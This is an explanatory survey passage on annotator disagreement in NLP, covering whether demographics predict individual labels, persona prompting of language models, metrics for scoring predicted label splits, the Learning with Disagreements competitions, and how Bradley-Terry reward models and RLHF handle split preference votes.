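Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 55% of A and 45% of B would call a comment toxic. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly detect the difference, but knowing a person's group raises the chance of guessing their label correctly only from 50% to 55%. If we assume that a member of A finds the comment toxic because most of A does, we commit the ecological fallacy, and we are wrong about 45% of A's members.

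When two equal groups average 50% between them, the share of the variation in labels that membership explains is the gap squared:

share explained = (0.55 − 0.45)² = 0.01

The other 99% of the variation is between people in the same group. A 20-point gap between groups would explain 4%, and a gap of about 71 points would explain half. Sometimes knowing a person's group doesn't change the best guess about their label. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B would flag a comment as toxic, the best guess for everyone is "not toxic".

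A small gap between groups can still change the majority label. In the first example, a large panel from A would probably label the comment toxic, and a large panel from B would probably label it not toxic. So if demographics predict individuals poorly, that is a reason not to simulate people from a description, but not a reason to stop recruiting varied annotators.

### What age, gender and education add

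Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for average differences between men's and women's annotations on four tasks: emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment and natural language inference. They shuffled the gender labels up to 10,000 times and checked how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one. Only sentiment showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Men chose the milder "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" ratings more often. Women also agreed with other women no more than they did with men.

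Even the sentiment result may be overstated, because the researchers chose what to compare after looking at charts of the data. On the other hand, only three men and three women annotated the headlines, far too few to rule out a difference. The study also didn't try to predict anyone's labels, but if two groups barely differ on average, knowing which group a person belongs to can't help much in predicting that person's labels.

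Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested prediction directly in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They took 5,002 annotators from the toxicity dataset that jury learning used, with about 22 labels each, and trained a model with a head for every annotator. They then added a layer between the shared encoder and the heads, so that all women's predictions, for example, passed through one layer and all men's through another. As a control, they shuffled annotators among the groups. This kept the extra parameters but removed any real information about gender. These are the F1 scores for individual labels:

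| Annotators | Heads only | With gender layers | With shuffled gender layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Because there were only 23 non-binary annotators, their scores varied by six or seven points between runs. Layers for age, education and sexual orientation didn't help significantly either. But the researchers tried only one attribute at a time, so their model couldn't learn that education matters differently for men and women.

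Orlikowski addressed that limitation in a second study with other colleagues, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. Before each text, they gave the model the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

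The four attributes improved predictions on every task when the texts were new but the annotators had been seen in training. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it made no substantial difference. For annotators not seen in training, both gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate politeness, it should have better predicted the ratings of older women it had never seen.

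The attributes seem to have helped by identifying individual annotators. Eight age bands, two genders, five racial categories and five levels of education would make 400 possible profiles, but the safety dataset has only 104 annotators, so many of them have a profile no one else shares. Orlikowski and colleagues found the largest gains among these annotators and no consistent improvement among those who shared a profile with many others.

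### Why did group features help jury learning?

Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, cut their model's error from 0.90 to 0.81 with group features alone. This is compatible with the result of Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) on the same dataset because the baselines differed. Gordon and colleagues added groups to a model with no information about the annotator, while Orlikowski and colleagues added them to a model that already had each person's labels. Nobody tested jury learning's network with individual identifiers but no groups, so it is unclear whether its group vectors add anything to what it learns about individuals.

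Some of jury learning's gain may also come from recognising individual annotators. Its test held out comments but not annotators, so the same people could appear in training and test, and the model had seven attributes that could help identify them. Fleisig and colleagues found that very few annotators in this dataset had the same full set of demographics and survey answers as someone else, though jury learning's seven attributes would single out fewer people.

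The dataset matters too. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to split the variation in ratings into a part explained by personal characteristics, a part due to differences between texts, and a remainder. The table shows their results for five of the ten datasets they analysed.

| Dataset | Personal characteristics | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
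| Toxicity (used by jury learning) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |

The last three are also in the 2025 study, so its model had much less signal to learn from than jury learning's did. The toxicity figure is the highest of the ten, probably in part because that dataset records attitudes and online habits as well as demographics. For comparison, similar variables explained 72% of the variation in Americans' reported votes for president in 2012. The regression ignores interactions between characteristics, so a better model might explain somewhat more. The unexplained variation includes stable personal taste, which an annotator model can learn, and people's inconsistency in their own answers, which it can't.

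Demographics probably matter more when a text concerns the annotator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite research finding that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others did, and they expect group layers to help more on such comments. Their data covered toxicity in a broad sense, so a benefit on a few targeted comments could have not shown up in the average.

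The number of labels per person should also matter, since a group average is most useful when a developer knows little else about the person. With about 20 labels per annotator, Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics improved predictions, but adding only identifiers to the text raised the error by 0.04. In the 2025 study, with roughly 40 to 350 labels per annotator, identifiers helped far more than demographics. Both teams supplied the identifiers as text, so that format can't be the whole reason they failed for Fleisig and colleagues. But the 2025 study also used a much larger model, and nobody has varied the number of labels while keeping everything else fixed.

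### The people who disagree are harder to predict

If a description can't replace a person's labels, a developer who wants a dissenter's view needs labels from that dissenter. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms do with such labels on 46 English datasets. The algorithms came from six families, including recommender systems, the model with a head per annotator, and simple averages. None used demographics, and every annotator had at least one label in the training data.

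For each text an annotator labelled, the researchers calculated the share of other annotators who gave a different answer. If five people split 3–2 on a comment, each of the two dissenters disagrees with three of the other four (75%), and each member of the majority disagrees with two of the other four (50%). An annotator's disagreement score is the average of these shares over all the texts they labelled. Their sparsity score is the share of the dataset's texts they didn't label.

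They then fitted a regression, which in outline is

error = baseline + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × sparsity + adjustment for number of test labels

The regression has a separate baseline for each combination of dataset and algorithm, so it compares people who labelled the same dataset and whose labels were predicted by the same algorithm. Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The error is the squared error divided by the square of the rating range, which makes errors on different rating scales comparable.

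Error clearly rose with disagreement (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 4, a coefficient of 0.025 means that squared error rises by 0.025 × 4² = 0.4 for each standard deviation in an annotator's tendency to disagree. If a model's squared error were 1.0 for an average annotator, it would be about 1.8 for an annotator two standard deviations above that. The result held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn and when they repeatedly resampled the families of datasets.

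This is a problem for jury learning, since a developer may put someone on the jury precisely because they see what the majority misses. Partial pooling plausibly explains the problem, since it pulls the predictions for an unusual person towards the common view before the jurors' votes are combined. Jury learning's errors were similar across races and genders, but this could still hide larger errors for dissenters, who can belong to any group. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't test jury learning itself, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

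Sparsity had no significant effect (interval −0.001 to 0.003, p = 0.158). The researchers had expected worse predictions for people with fewer labels, and they suggest that people who withhold data for privacy probably won't get worse predictions as a result. There are reasons to doubt that this applies to people with very few labels. The regression gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, because their errors are less noisy, so prolific annotators influenced the result most. Mokhberian and colleagues' tests showed how much that can matter.

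The study is also correlational. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't remove anyone's labels to see what happened, and people who label little may differ in other ways. The disagreement score can't distinguish someone with a consistent minority view from someone who clicks at random. Both often disagree with other people, but no algorithm could predict the random clicker well. Having annotators label some items twice would help to separate the two. Until someone does this, the 0.025 can't be read as a measure of how badly models treat minority opinions. Lowmanstone and colleagues also suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models might write guidelines that raise agreement. This could work, but partly by removing the dissent that perspectivists want the model to learn.

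### Asking a language model to play the part

Persona prompting doesn't use the person's labels. A developer writes a description such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree" into a language model's instructions and asks it to rate the comment as she would. In principle, this would let an Indian forum fill a jury even though the dataset has no Indian annotators.

Hu and Collier tried this with six large models, including GPT-4, on four datasets. On the toxicity dataset, the descriptions reduced the average error by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, but the share of variation in people's ratings that the predictions explained fell by one percentage point. This suggests that the descriptions mostly moved the models' ratings closer to the general human level and did little to help the models distinguish one annotator from another. GPT-4 started with the lowest error, and its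 error rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90.

The gains were largest where annotators disagreed often but only slightly. A description might move a rating from 3 to 4, but rarely from 0 to 4. On politeness, descriptions helped least with texts that split people between a few distant ratings, such as two choosing 0 and three choosing 4, which is the kind of split where a dissenter's view matters most.

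The models could use descriptions that contained relevant information. On questions from an American election survey, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often captured none of it. The six models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but no model can recover information that a description doesn't contain. In the 2025 study, Llama 3 couldn't predict new people's labels from their demographics even after fine-tuning on thousands of real labels.

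A model can also turn a tendency into a stereotype. If it always gave a group's most common answer, every simulated member of A in the earlier example would call the comment toxic and no simulated member of B would, so a 10-point gap would become a 100-point gap. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) cite research by Shibani Santurkar and others in which chat models given a demographic description put most of their probability on a single answer. Chen and Lee found the opposite fault in their trained annotator model, which made groups look too similar. A developer can't assume either method will get the size of a difference right.

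Recent work has mostly reinforced these doubts. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that persona prompting often fails for the groups it is supposed to represent. It proposes using human labels to correct the language model's answers, and it estimates only group averages. This is a more modest goal, and it avoids the ecological fallacy as long as nobody applies the averages to individuals.

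The descriptions can introduce errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the improvised methods developers usually use to generate personas with a language model produce systematic biases in the simulations. The wording of persona prompts also varies. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) draws on prompts from 47 earlier papers, which differ in how they assign the role and how they signal demographics. But Hu and Collier found that rewording or reordering the description made little difference in their tests.

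A model given no persona can still match some groups' ratings more closely than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares 23 models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with the spread of labels in each human group. Without a persona, the models tended to match White, college-educated annotators.

### Panels of language models

Developers also combine the votes of several language models used as judges, sometimes calling the result a panel or a jury. Unlike in jury learning, these votes don't correspond to human annotators whose own labels a developer could compare them with. If three of five models label a comment toxic, the split reflects differences in the models' training and prompts, and isn't evidence that 40% of any human population would disagree.

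Such a panel may still be useful, for example if one model makes careless mistakes that the others don't. But adding models won't necessarily widen the range of views. If they all lean towards the same group of annotators, a majority vote will keep that lean. Giving each model a different persona doesn't turn the panel into a human jury, and the developer would still need labels from real members of each group to find out whether the simulated ones resemble them.

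## How is a model tested when there is no single right answer?

Suppose a filter calls our 3–2 comment toxic. It is right if we test it against the majority label, but if we test it against each of the five annotators, it is right for three and wrong for two. Since Basile and colleagues criticized tests that use only the majority label, researchers have developed several that take the dissenters into account. Some score a model on its verdict, some on the split it predicts, and others on its prediction for each annotator.

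### Scoring a verdict against settled opinions

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, published a year before the jury learning paper, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked what share of people would agree with a classifier's verdicts. To avoid penalising a classifier for an annotator's slips or passing moods, they compared each verdict with the annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times.

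Nobody asks annotators the same question many times, but some datasets include a few repeats. Let f be the chance that an annotator departs from their primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them departs from it, so

self-disagreement = 2f(1 − f)

A developer can measure self-disagreement, solve for f, and correct the observed split:

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

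The correction gives different results for the two earlier pools, which both split 60/40. In the pool with two camps, nobody changes their answer, so f is 0 and the split stays at 60/40. In the pool where each annotator says "toxic" 60% of the time, self-disagreement is 48% and f is 0.4. The corrected "toxic" share is 100%, because "toxic" is everyone's more frequent answer.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 100,696 repeated annotations. Few comments had enough repeats to analyze individually, so the researchers pooled comments with similar splits. On comments that about 60% of annotators had called "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This makes f about 0.18, which turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35. They then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected split and scored the classifier against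 all ten.

Pooling can hide the difference the method is meant to find. If people firmly disagreed with each other on half the 60/40 comments and were each unsure about the other half, the pooled correction would give about 64% for both kinds. The right answer is 60% for the first kind and 100% for the second. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy they got by using each person's most frequent answer.

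### What the fall from 0.95 to 0.73 means

In the paper's best-known result, the correction lowers ROC AUC on the Jigsaw task from 0.95 to 0.73, according to the abstract. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Those two figures belong to different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score against majority labels, while the 0.73 is what a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority label would score against primary labels. For a like-for-like comparison, Gordon and colleagues trained a popular design from a public competition on the dataset. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against primary labels, and the share of "toxic" labels it caught fell from 83% with majority labels to 50% with primary labels.

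Both tests used the same classifier. The lower score means that if one annotator finds a comment toxic and another finds a different comment harmless, the classifier ranks the first as more toxic only about 73% of the time. Much of the drop comes from annotators disagreeing about the same comment, since no single verdict can match all of them.

| Task | Oracle's score against all raw labels | Oracle's score against primary labels |
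|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of climate articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on websites (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Word senses (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The oracle would get a perfect score on all five tasks if it were tested against majority labels. That score would be nearly fair for word senses but badly misleading for toxicity and credibility. The credibility figure is rough because that dataset has only 50 articles and no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues had to estimate f from how well a recommender-style model could reproduce each annotator's labels. On the Jigsaw data, estimating f this way raised the oracle's score from 0.734 to 0.806.

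The oracle's accuracy is the highest any classifier could reach, but its ROC AUC is not, although the paper describes both as upper limits. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that 60% of people find toxic and one that everybody does. A model that ranked the second comment higher would get a better ROC AUC.

### Four ways to score a predicted split

A test of verdicts suits a filter that has to keep or remove each comment. But if a model outputs a split, perhaps because developers trained it on soft labels, they may want to know how close that split is to the real one. Four measures are common:

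- Cross-entropy is the penalty used in soft-label training.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the midpoint between the predicted and real splits, and averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that midpoint.
- Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between predicted and real shares.
- Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one split into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far.

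Suppose the real split is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. One model predicts 95% toxic, and another predicts 20%.

| Measure (lower is better) | Predicts 95% toxic | Predicts 20% toxic | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.229 | 1.055 | 20% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.097 | 0.086 | 20% |
| Manhattan distance | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.35 | 0.40 | 95% |

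The first model is closer in percentage points and gets the majority label right. Its cross-entropy is worse because it assigned only 5% probability to an answer that 40% of people gave. If it had assigned that answer zero probability, its cross-entropy would have been infinite.

According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), Giulia Rizzi and colleagues (2024) found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes-or-no tasks better. They also found that none of the measures they analysed compares models fairly when there are more than two classes. Xu and Jurgens mention two of the properties at issue, symmetry and fair penalties. If the real figure is 60%, predictions of 95% and 25% are both 35 points off, but their cross-entropies are 1.229 and 0.947. The lowest possible cross-entropy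 also rises with disagreement, so developers can't compare scores between datasets whose annotators disagree to different degrees.

There is still a case for cross-entropy when each item has few votes. Suppose 20% of people would call a comment toxic, and three annotators vote on it. A model gets the best average cross-entropy by predicting 20%, but the best average Manhattan distance by predicting 0%, because all three annotators will say "not toxic" 51% of the time. The average distance is 0.400 for a prediction of 0% and 0.410 for the true 20%, so Manhattan distance slightly rewards a model for leaving out a minority that exists.

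Wasserstein distance is most useful for ratings. If everyone gives a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 2 for everyone is much closer than one that predicts 6. Manhattan distance is 2 for both models, whereas Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 5 for the second.

### The right split from the wrong people

None of these four measures depends on who gave which answer. Suppose annotators A, B and C call a comment toxic and D and E don't. A model that attributes the "toxic" votes to C, D and E predicts the 3–2 split correctly but gets four of the five annotators wrong. Anyone who wants to use the model for jury learning needs to test it on individual labels, for instance by measuring the share it gets wrong.

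A model can predict individual annotators as well as possible and still get the group's split wrong. If the dissenters vary at random, as in one of the earlier examples, the model makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "toxic" for all five people. It is wrong 40% of the time, and its five predictions add up to a unanimous vote. A developer can avoid this by averaging the predicted probabilities across annotators instead of counting predicted votes.

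### Three public competitions

Researchers have compared methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. Teams train on the same datasets, then predict labels the organisers have kept hidden.

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and Dumitrache, 2021) describes the first edition, which covered language and images. It used six existing datasets, only one of them on a subjective task (humour). The organisers scored systems on F1 against gold labels and on cross-entropy against the distribution of annotators' labels. More than 100 research groups downloaded the data, but very few entered. The organisers later suggested that their baselines may have been too hard to beat, or that few groups had expertise in both language and vision.

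*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second edition drew 30 teams and used four datasets, covering hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and offensive tweets. The main measure was cross-entropy. The winning team, Duxy, scored between 0.185 and 0.472, while the baseline, which always gave the most common label a probability of 1, scored between 2.7 and 8.9.

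That baseline is very easy to beat on cross-entropy because it puts all the probability on one label. A program that answered 50/50 every time would have scored 0.693, if the organisers used natural logarithms. On the hate speech dataset, eight of the 25 systems did worse than that.

The top two teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the weakest, and none of the seven best teams published a paper. It is therefore hard to tell why the best systems did well. Systems that used information about the annotators generally did better. The 14 best systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time on the most divided items, but some of those labels were arbitrary because the organisers had broken ties at random.

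In the third edition, in 2025, teams could predict the split of labels, each annotator's label, or both. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for splits over categories and Wasserstein distance for splits over ratings. They scored predictions of individual labels by the share that were wrong for categories, and by the average error as a fraction of the scale for ratings. These are the results for Opt-ICL, the overall winner, and twinhter, which came third. The baseline gives every item the most frequent answer or split in the training data.

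| Dataset | Split: baseline | Split: Opt-ICL | Split: twinhter | Individuals: baseline | Individuals: Opt-ICL | Individuals: twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (rated 1 to 6) | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony (yes or no, nine languages) | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase (rated −5 to 5) | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
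| Inference (three labels) | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL is a large language model trained further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it uses a prompt filled with as many of that person's past labels as possible. Removing these examples made the results much worse, while removing demographics made almost no difference, as Orlikowski and colleagues' work would suggest. The runner-up also used a large language model, with ten past examples per annotator in the prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that combining these individual predictions gave competitive soft labels. All three top teams built their soft labels this way.

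On irony, the language models barely beat the baseline at predicting individual annotators' labels. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline. Opt-ICL's predictions of how annotators would split were off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. There may be less room for improvement than these errors suggest, because each observed split comes from only about five votes, and even a perfect prediction would often miss it.

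The gains were much larger on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled every item. On these tasks, twinhter's BERT-based system beat the large language models. The annotators had also written explanations for their labels, and the best systems used those explanations. An explanation can easily reveal the label it justifies, so the results may not hold for annotators who don't explain their labels.

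LPI-RIT, the extended version of DisCo, scored worse than the baseline in both tasks on all three datasets it entered. The PromotionGo team tied for first place on predicting how annotators split over irony, after training its system directly on the absolute error that Manhattan distance measures. Leonardelli and colleagues caution that every annotator in the test data had appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators.

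### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Developers have improved language models at mathematics and programming by training them to reason at length and rewarding answers that a program can verify. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether this also helps models predict how annotators will split between labels. They compared 60 setups on three tasks, varying the size of the model, how it expressed the predicted split, and how they steered it. This kind of reasoning made the predictions worse, although asking an ordinary RLHF-trained model to think step by step improved them.

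This makes some sense, because training on verifiable answers rewards a model for settling on one answer, and a comment that splits annotators 60/40 doesn't have one. Xu and Jurgens cite a supporting 2026 study by Beiduo Chen and colleagues, which found that long chains of reasoning mainly determine a model's final answer and do little to help it predict the share of annotators who chose each label.

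One team in the 2025 competition generated several answers per item and found that averaging them or taking a vote reliably helped, but picking the single best answer, which works well in mathematics, didn't. Another team generated 128 explanations for each inference item and measured how far these supported different readings. It tied for first place on predicting how annotators split on that dataset, with a distance of 0.308. So extra computation can help if the model uses it to explore several answers. These are early results, and models trained since may behave differently.

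### What a perfect score leaves undecided

Every test in this section measures how well a model reproduces the opinions of the annotators in a dataset. On fairness, Xu and Jurgens similarly point out that researchers often report that a model predicts one group's opinions less accurately than another's, but rarely say what result would count as fair.

Correctly predicting how annotators disagree does not settle what to do with the content. In the 2023 hate speech dataset, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three labelled each of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group didn't. A model could predict both the 3–3 split and all six votes on such a tweet, scoring perfectly on both measures, but a platform would still have to decide whether to remove it. The competition that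 used the dataset chose the majority label for these tied tweets at random.

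## What does a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

When annotators are evenly split on a tweet, a platform can decide the case by hand, but nobody can do that for every reply a chatbot might write. RLHF relies on a reward model's scores instead. The effect of a 3–2 vote therefore depends on how developers turn votes into scores and how strongly they train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

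### From votes to scores

Let r_A and r_B be the scores that a reward model gives to two responses to the same request. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

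If three of five annotators prefer A and the developer keeps all five votes, the loss is the soft loss from the toxicity example, with this probability as p. It is lowest at p = 0.6, where

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The majority-label loss is lowest at p = 1, which no finite score gap can reach, so training on that label alone pushes the gap up without limit. The gap stops growing only if something else limits it, such as a penalty on large scores or similar pairs on which the majority voted the other way.

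### How 60% becomes 98%

Developers next train the language model to score well without straying too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. They maximise

average score − β × (Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the cost of straying. The best possible language model under this rule gives each response y the probability

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × e^(score of y / β)

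If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the odds of A become e^(gap/β). These are the resulting chances of A when the reward model has learned the annotators' split exactly:

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The chatbot reproduces the annotators' split only when β is 1. At 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time, so a user could hardly tell a 60/40 question from a 90/10 one. Keeping every vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will reflect the disagreement, even if the reward model learns it perfectly.

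Reproducing the split may not be right for a chatbot, though. If 60% of users prefer response A to response B and the chatbot writes A for a random 60% of all users, only 52% get the response they prefer. If it always writes A, 60% do. Random variation gives some of the minority the response they prefer, but it also gives B to some users who prefer A.

### A hidden voting rule

With three or more responses, even the scores can misrepresent the votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives.

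Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third.

| Response | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Borda count | Fitted score (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A wins both of its comparisons, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the language model started out equally likely to write each response and was trained on these scores with β at 0.1, it would write B about 95% of the time.

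B may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But B wins only because the options included C, which is nobody's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and training can adjust each response's score freely. Many preference datasets have only two responses per request, so a third response can affect their scores only through what the network learns from other requests. It is hard to say how often real reward models reverse a majority this way.

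Votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point each from seeing the information, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 points each. The average user gains 3.2 points, but users vote 4–1 against the information, so the fitted gap is −1.39. If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, the votes would be the same, but the average user would lose 0.4 points.

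No training method can recover the average from such votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to comparison data in general. Ratings would capture some of the missing information but give the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. Pooling votes does much less harm when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, adding the same kind of random error to every response. The scores then generally still rank responses by their average value.

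### Giving each response a spread of scores

Their remedy is a distributional reward model. One version gives each response a bell curve of scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

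For a 60% preference, the fraction inside the brackets has to be about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 1 apart with a combined spread of 4. A single pair of responses isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the model has to estimate the spread from many other comparisons involving similar responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half, and the reward models received no information about which instruction applied. In the bell-curve version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data, and 53% on the combined data. The model's output on the combined data evidently reflected the conflicting standards behind the votes.

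They then used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In the "cautious" rows below, each response's score is the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
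| Separate score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, the distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. The rule helped because a harmful answer can be very good by one criterion and very bad by the other.

This is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, since the hidden context in the test was a difference in instructions. Applied to people, the cautious rule favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes. In the Pell Grant example, the 1st percentile is −1 for including the information and 0 for omitting it, so the rule would favour omitting it even if the model predicted each student's gain exactly.

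### Why annotators split over chatbot replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes behind two preference datasets whose original releases included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treats the difference between an annotator's ratings of two responses as a preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including some that the original release left out because annotators disagreed too much.

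Here, a pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

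| Cause | What annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
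| Capabilities | Claims that the chatbot can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table supports this only in part. Its last row covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may have missed and another thought unimportant. It has no row for careless clicks, so it can't show how common they are. The researchers identified causes by examining split pairs, but a difference in length between two responses isn't necessarily what divided the annotators. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. Some of the preferences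 may also be unstable, as in the repeat tests on PRISM.

Still, most of these causes are differences that sensible people could have. Neither annotator is mistaken if one wants a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace and the other wants the 356-word version.

### Can a reward model tell which pairs will split?

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed, and a similar probability when they split. Training on every vote lowered the average for agreed pairs to 0.67, but it was still similar to the average for split pairs.

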